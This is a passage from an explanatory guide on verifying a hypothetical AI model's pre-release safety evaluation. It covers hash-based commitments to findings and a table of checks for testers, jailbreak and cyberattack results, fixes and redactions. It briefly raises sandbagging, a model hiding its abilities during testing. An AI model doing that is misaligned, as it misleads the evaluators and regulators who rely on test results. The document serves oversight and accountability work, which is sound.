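4. Three months later, it reveals the result and the secret number. Anyone can repeat the division and get 1,716.

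If the evaluator changed the result to 2 successes and kept the same secret number, the calculation would start from 22,004,831 and leave a remainder of 4,393, which readers would see didn't match. The secret number is there to stop people from guessing the result early. Without it, a computer could instantly try all 201 possible results for 200 requests.

This simple rule is too weak for real use because the evaluator could cheat by claiming 2 successes and a secret number of 2154, which would also leave a remainder of 1,716. Real commitments use a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 64-character fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. To cheat, the evaluator would have to prepare two lists with the same fingerprint before publishing it, and the best known general method takes about 2^128 attempts. At a trillion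 attempts a second, that would take about 10^19 years. The secret number also has to be far longer, so that nobody can guess it.

If the fingerprint matches, readers know that the list existed by the publication date and that nobody has altered it since. The date helps show whether the people who approved the release could have seen the findings.

A matching fingerprint does not show that the list was complete or accurate. Model M's evaluator had results for jailbreaks and cyberattacks, and an entry for the sandbagging test that it couldn't run. If it had left out that entry before computing the fingerprint, the shortened list would still match. A list with a false success rate would match too. The evaluator could also publish fingerprints of two different lists and later reveal only the list that suited it, so evaluators need to send all fingerprints to one agreed place, such as a government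 institute.

An evaluator could make omissions easier to detect by publishing a fingerprint of its test plan before testing begins and revealing the plan later. If the plan included a test for sandbagging, for example, readers would know to look for the result. This wouldn't help with a problem that the evaluator found by accident and never wrote down.

The testers could also publish a separate fingerprint for each finding. Model M would have 12 fingerprints. If the testers revealed 11 findings and kept one dangerous attack private, readers would know that exactly one was missing.

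### The best check for each part of Model M's record

| Part of the record | Best available check | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Testers and their ties | Ask each organisation, and have an auditor read the contracts and payments | That testers declared pending job offers and personal ties |
| 594 hours of testing | Compare the testers' timesheets with the developer's server logs | That the testers used the hours well |
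| Versions M-1 and M-2 | Compare the hashes of their weights with the released model's | That every customer gets the released version, unless the developer offers a way to verify it |
| Access and instructions | Have the testers confirm them, and read the agreements | That the developer's reasons for refusing access were the real ones |
| The 12 findings | Compare the entries with the transcripts, and check them against fingerprints published before release | That nobody left out a finding before computing the fingerprints |
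| No successes in 600 cyberattack attempts | Repeat the test with new techniques, first with the filters off and then on | That the model did not hide its ability |
| Seven verified fixes and two untested changes | Invite the original testers back to try the attacks and new variants | That the developer does not weaken the safeguards in a later update |
| The release decision | Let an embedded evaluator read the recommendation, the minutes and any objections | That staff wrote down their real reasons |
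| Redactions | Have the evaluator state what they affect, and ask a second reader with full access to check | That both readers saw all the relevant material and judged it fairly |
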